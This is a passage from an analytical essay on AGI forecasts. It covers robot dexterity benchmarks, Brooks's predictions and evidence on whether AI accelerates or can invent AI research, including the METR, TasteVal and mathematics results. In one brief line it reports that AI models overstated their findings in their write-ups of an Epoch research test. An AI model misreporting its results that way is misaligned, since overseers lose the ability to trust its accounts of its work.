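| VLAct | Short and long jobs with one arm | – | 92.5% for short jobs | 82.5% for long jobs, with credit for completed steps |
| V-JEPA 2 | Moving a cup or a box | 62 hours of robot video, plus internet video | – | 65–80% |

The tasks differ too much to show which system is best, and the samples are small. VLAct, for example, was tested ten times on each task. But success usually drops when the surroundings or the objects change, and even the better scores are far too low for a home, where a robot that fails one job in five could break something every day.

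The two approaches are also starting to merge. Xiaomi's team describes world-action models, which use a video model to predict what will happen and choose movements partly from that prediction. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks, one such model, X-WAM, succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 14% for Xiaomi's own model. This result isn't evidence against JEPA, because world-action models generally build on video generators, an approach LeCun considers a mistake.

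### A language model at the controls

In July, the record on RoboDojo was 14%. By October, GPT-6 Astra, which is not a specialised robot model, had reached 81.9%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on twelve benchmarks, mostly in simulation, without changing its weights. Before each test, Astra studied recorded demonstrations and wrote itself a package of instructions, example movements and small programs. This preparation raised its success rate on one benchmark from 71% to 91%, which is further evidence that good notes can replace some kinds of learning.

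The researchers allowed Astra ten times the usual number of steps for its 81.9% score. With the standard limit, it scored roughly a third of that, which was still about twice Xiaomi's result. Astra used the extra steps to detect failed attempts and try something else. It also scored 87.3% on DexJoCo, a set of simulated tasks for robot hands with fingers.

The researchers tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups, including a humanoid. It was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long jobs. There was less room for trial and error, because real attempts take time and can do damage. Astra also often could not tell whether it had succeeded. In a separate prototype test where the world kept moving while Astra was thinking, its information was sometimes out of date by the time it acted. The researchers concluded that Astra had "largely crossed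 the threshold of embodied competence" but was not yet practical.

Astra's results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn to act in space, but weaker evidence against the claim that robots will be slow to arrive, because Astra is too slow and expensive for ordinary work. Faster chips and a quick controller for fine movements might fix much of this, and both require engineering rather than a scientific breakthrough.

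### Brooks on the sense of touch

Brooks thinks today's robots are learning from the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he points out that machine learning's great successes used inputs that engineers had already prepared well. Speech recognition, for example, relied on methods telephone engineers had developed to compress speech while keeping it understandable. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Yet the humanoid robot makers Tesla and Figure say they are training their machines on video of people working.

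To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and no robot hand has nearly as many.

The experiment shows that touch is very useful, but the woman did light the match, even though she had no time to practise without feeling. Surgeons who use the da Vinci robot have had that practice. For over twenty years they tied stitches almost entirely by sight, because the robot gave them essentially no sense of force until a new version came out in 2024. If a person can do a task through a robot's cameras, the cameras supply enough information for that task, and a machine could in principle learn it. Brooks still has a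 good case for tasks that people can't do remotely, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag or supporting someone who is about to fall.

Brooks made a list of dated predictions in 2018 and scores them every January. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's score in January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
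| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of one city | 2032 | Looked true eight years early, but people help remotely | About one stop for help every 200 miles |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Unlikely to come sooner | Waymo open in 14 cities |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None, because stairs and clutter defeat them | – |
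| Robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Only demonstrations of single tasks | – |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030, and by 2040 | Very slow progress, except with suction grippers | Astra's results in simulation |

This is a good record, and Brooks says he was slightly too optimistic overall. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something arrives early, so caution improves the score. He also refuses to count Waymo as driverless because of the remote workers, which seems too strict now that the California figures are available. In January he wrote that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel, the Cybercab, was "years away from any realistic deployment", but it went into service in September.

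Brooks also expects it to be more than ten years before anyone profits from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity. Scientific American notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had called the wider problem "a few-years-away problem" six months earlier. The strongest evidence against Brooks so far is Astra's performance with simulated hands, but his prediction concerns robots that customers can use. A robot that does useful work with its fingers in ordinary homes, at a profit, before late 2035 would prove him wrong.

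Some of his objections have little to do with AI. A humanoid robot twice as tall as another weighs about eight times as much, so it releases far more energy when it falls. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one that is walking. Light robots are safer but can't lift a person out of bed, and better learning won't solve that problem without better mechanical design.

### Which forecasts need robots

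Only some of the forecasts require physical ability. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has an even-odds date of 2047, and full automation both require it. Both also require machines to work "unaided", so even a taxi that needs remote help every 200 miles falls short. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The LEAP panel's forecast for 2050, the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage all leave out physical work, so slow progress in robotics is no reason to doubt those three.

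The difficulty of acting in the physical world is a reason for caution about forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but not a strong one. Brooks, one of the field's best-known sceptics, hopes for dexterous robot hands by 2040. But he also predicts that no robot will seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, which is harder to reconcile with HLMI by 2047.

A convincing test would place a robot, trained with present methods, in each of a hundred homes it had never seen. The residents would choose the chores, and the robot would have to work about as fast as a person, without remote help, and succeed 99% of the time without breaking more than a person does. If it passed, present methods would be enough for housework. An earlier sign would be a failure rate that fell by much more than a fifth with each doubling of data, because developers could then reach 99%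 with an amount of data they could afford to collect. If failures stopped falling as the data grew, and fell again only when robots had better touch sensors, Brooks would be right that the robots had lacked adequate touch sensing.

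## Can AI make the missing discoveries itself?

Premise 3 of the missing-breakthrough argument, that no one knows how to get the missing ability, would stop mattering if AI systems found the method themselves. The yearly chance of a discovery would then rise with the ability of the systems looking for it, and any discovery that improved AI would raise the chance of the next one. Forecasters could no longer rely on how long discoveries took when only people were searching.

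Premise 2, that scaling present methods cannot yield the missing ability, would also be in doubt. If a scaled-up language model worked out how to build a network that never forgets, present methods would have yielded that ability indirectly. A critic therefore has to claim both that scaling can't produce the ability and that it can't produce a system capable of discovering how to build it.

Whether AI can do research depends on which part of research people mean. To help with catastrophic forgetting, an AI could run an experiment, such as training a network on a hundred tasks in a row and measuring how much it remembers of the first. It could improve a known method, perhaps by finding that mixing in 5% of old examples protects old skills almost as well as mixing in 20%. Or it could invent a method, such as a new rule for updating weights that needs no old examples. Only invention would directly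 supply a missing breakthrough, though faster experiments also help human inventors.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

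Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

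METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Taken literally, the guess means that AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so progress without it would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6. With the 1.4 figure, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.3.

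Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the visible trend depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The faster rise in scores is fairly well supported, but the 80% is an informed guess that readers have to take on trust.

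A small experiment measured the effect on researchers more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups used AI, the gain over working without it should be larger. But the experiment was a pilot on one task with an obvious measure of success.

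Estimates of the total gain per researcher vary widely. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. His colleagues partly disagree with him. Anthropic's employees informally put their gain at about twelvefold. Self-reports like this deserve suspicion, because in a 2025 METR trial experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

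### Choosing the next experiment

Faster coding is of limited use to a researcher who runs the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The model described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next. It had 40 hours on one high-end processor for each of eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

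Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same budget and coding agent, and kept the best human attempt at each task. If an expert reached a score after 40 hours and a model reached it after 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months since then.

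The quality of the final result, by contrast, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no clear acceleration. Recent models have therefore mainly become much quicker at reaching a good result, while the results themselves have improved at the same pace as before.

The tasks also left out much of what makes research difficult. Someone else had chosen the problem, and every experiment received a quick, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the best human runs, the experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical experiments, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

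To look for inventions, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, and "modified" ones changed the structure of a part. None were "invented", which required at least one part that did not exist in the literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the most successful runs also contained no inventions.

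The human experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so this result is not strong evidence that AI doesn't invent. Forty hours on one processor is probably too little for invention, or the tasks may not have required it. The study shows that models are now very good at improving known methods, but not whether they could do more.

### What AI proved between September and November

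Mathematics provides much better evidence of original discovery. In several of the results from autumn 2026, AI found something that specialists had sought for decades or had assumed did not exist.

**Navier–Stokes.** The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve it in 88 hours, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). That is about 100 years of continuous work if all the agents ran throughout. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked research details. If they are right, the agents may not have found the approach on their own, though this would not affect the proof.

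**3SUM and shortest paths.** 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could do substantially better. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two of them then simplified and strengthened. The new exponent for 3SUM would halve the work only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, so the result has no practical use yet. It matters because many other results in computer science rested on the old assumption.

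The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and the standard fast method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* data points. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI that very slightly reduce the number of steps for this calculation and for multiplying large whole numbers. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the minimum for the Fourier transform, in the standard model of such calculations, is about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations, as Andreas Maier (December 2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. A computer has checked the proof.

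The **Riemann hypothesis** is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it on 20 November while working with internal Claude models. In July, he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to another famous conjecture. An expert and AI produced both results together, so we can't tell from them what the models could have done alone.

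OpenAI's October results are harder to attribute to human guidance. An unreleased model produced 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt.

Together these results refute the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know. A critic can still reply that a proof may combine known techniques in a new way without creating a new concept. That distinction is fair, but it may not do much to show that AI can't make the missing discoveries, because most of the ideas behind today's AI, including reasoning models, were also new combinations of familiar parts.

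### Attempts to invent new AI methods

AI has done much worse when the task was to invent a method for AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI based on a recently published training method called self-distillation policy optimization. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets one score for a whole attempt. With the new method, it also gets feedback on what went wrong and uses it to reassess each step it took. Training then moves the model towards those better-informed judgements.

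GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had no information about this method and had to find something as good. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. Their write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models whose training had included the method did better but still did not fully match it, which suggests that part of the difficulty was getting a known idea to work. The human method was a fairly modest advance, so the result is discouraging for anyone who expects AI to find a new paradigm soon. But the test covered only one method, and a stronger model than either Sol or Fable 5 was available by October.

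In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional money for processors. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

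The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed despite starting with promising hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had started with. They tested these on tiny or artificial datasets, got poor results and dropped them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

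Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had their own solutions in mind. Even so, the faults were too serious to be explained by the graders' personal preferences.

AI may struggle partly because it is poor at judging which ideas deserve the effort. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while people agreed with one another about 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, compares AI proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions fairly well but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people,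 so a model would lose marks for an original and better idea.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Shallow and deep improvements

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. The contest records each improvement, so we can look more closely at what AI adds.

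In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models attempted a version of the contest that counts training steps. They made 153 runs without internet access, some lasting over a week. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, and the best ones stood out by experimenting more carefully. They repeated tests with borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, since a change that does nothing at first may help once others are in place.

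*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an analysis from METR, distinguishes shallow improvements to the speedrun, such as adjusting a learning rate, from deep ones. It counts Muon, a training method that people developed in October 2024, as deep. During training, most of the adjustment to a block of weights often goes in a few dominant directions. Muon evens out the adjustment across directions, so the network also learns from weaker signals. This cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers have since used versions of Muon to train very large models.

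The AI models in Prime Intellect's experiment started from a recipe that already included Muon, so their 82% is impressive evidence that AI can build on a deep idea, but not that it could have come up with one. People rarely come up with deep ideas either. A fair comparison would count how many ideas like Muon human contestants produced for the same amount of work, and the number would be small.

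### Why mathematics may be a special case

A model can solve a mathematical problem even if nearly all its attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten, and a proof checker can identify them with little computation.

Suppose that 10,000 agents each propose a way to make a network remember what it learns, and that ten of the proposals are good. If a reviewer wrongly approves just 1% of the bad ones, about 100 bad ideas will survive alongside the ten good ones. Somebody has to test all 110, possibly by training a large model with each. A better reviewer could prevent this, but nobody knows whether AI can be one. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds. The drafts were all bad, so the rejections were correct, but the reviewer might have rejected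 good papers too.

Mathematicians had also stated the famous problems precisely in advance. A researcher looking for what is still missing for AGI may first have to work out what the problem is, and present models seem weakest at that.

Even in mathematics, public successes give little idea of the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped. They therefore chose 68 open problems in advance and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. If every attempt used its full budget, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each.

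This suggests that it was still unusual for a publicly available model on a modest budget to solve a hard problem on demand. It is consistent with the autumn's results, because OpenAI and Anthropic used stronger internal models and, in at least one case, far more computing. Even at a dollar per agent-hour, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would cost $880,000.

Some problems in AI research, such as catastrophic forgetting, are easy to measure, which makes them more like problems in mathematics. If the abilities still missing for AGI are all this easy to test, AI might search for them much as it searches for proofs. The main risk is that small-scale tests mislead. For example, a search limited to small networks could easily have undervalued the transformer.

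### How computing and slow experiments could cap the feedback

If better AI speeds up research and that research produces better AI, progress could accelerate on its own. How far the acceleration goes depends heavily on whether ideas can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and programming and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project still takes 5.5 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if that work took no time, the experiments would still take five days, so the project could go at most twice as fast.

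That may be too pessimistic, since a researcher with more time to think can choose better experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic formula that allows for this. In one version, the rate of algorithmic progress *R* depends equally on research labour *L* and computing for experiments *E*:

R = √(L · E)

If *E* stays the same, a tenfold gain in labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast.

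| Speed-up in thinking and programming | Overall, if half of each project is waiting | Overall, under the square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 |

Cotra also uses the formula to work out the gain in labour from the rate of progress. If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute, she reasons, it must have made algorithms improve about two to three times as fast. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold gain in labour. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are uncertain. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 1.9, the necessary gain in labour is much smaller.

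Choosing experiments more efficiently can loosen the limit. If the researcher on the ten-day project also chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, as Opus 5.5 did, the five days of waiting would fall to 2.2, and the overall speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 3.7. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the model's estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone could sustain accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that work on one processor predicts work on hundreds of thousands.

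The other unknown is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI ability also doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, so progress accelerates. Now suppose limited computing means each doubling of ability speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.4, as the square-root formula implies. The same doublings then take 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months, so a moderate shortage of computing is enough to turn acceleration into a gradual slowdown.

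There is little sign of such a shortage so far. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By then OpenAI had more computing power as well as better coding agents, so the record doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

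It also expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time, which is a reason to be careful with extrapolations of automation. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects from such data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But if AI can't speed up the last tenth of the work, research can't become more than ten times as fast.

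Some experiments are slow for reasons unrelated to chips. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions real-world data collection as a possible bottleneck. Robots, for example, have to practise on real objects. Finding out whether an AI keeps improving at a job over a year takes a year, unless a shorter test turns out to predict the result. Dexterity and lasting learning are among the leading candidates for what is still missing, so feedback from AI research is likely to help least where the argument for missing breakthroughs is strongest.

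### An invention trial

Benchmark scores can't show whether AI can invent, because both new ideas and better tuning raise them. A trial would have to examine the ideas themselves. The organisers could choose ten open problems in machine learning, including catastrophic forgetting, and fix the scoring in advance. AI systems and human teams would work on them for a year with equal computing budgets. Nobody would help the AI systems choose among their ideas, and the organisers would publish every failure.

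Specialists who did not know where each method came from would then judge whether its central part already existed in the literature. An independent developer would test the best methods on models a hundred times larger than those used in the search, since an idea that works only in small networks would not bring AGI closer.

If the AI systems solved even one or two of the problems with a new method that held up at scale, premise 3 would no longer be a reason to expect a long wait. If the human teams kept producing such methods and several generations of AI did not, critics could reasonably say that AI speeds up everything except the step their argument depends on. If nobody invented anything, as happened in TasteVal, the organisers would need to allow more time or choose easier problems before drawing a conclusion about AI.
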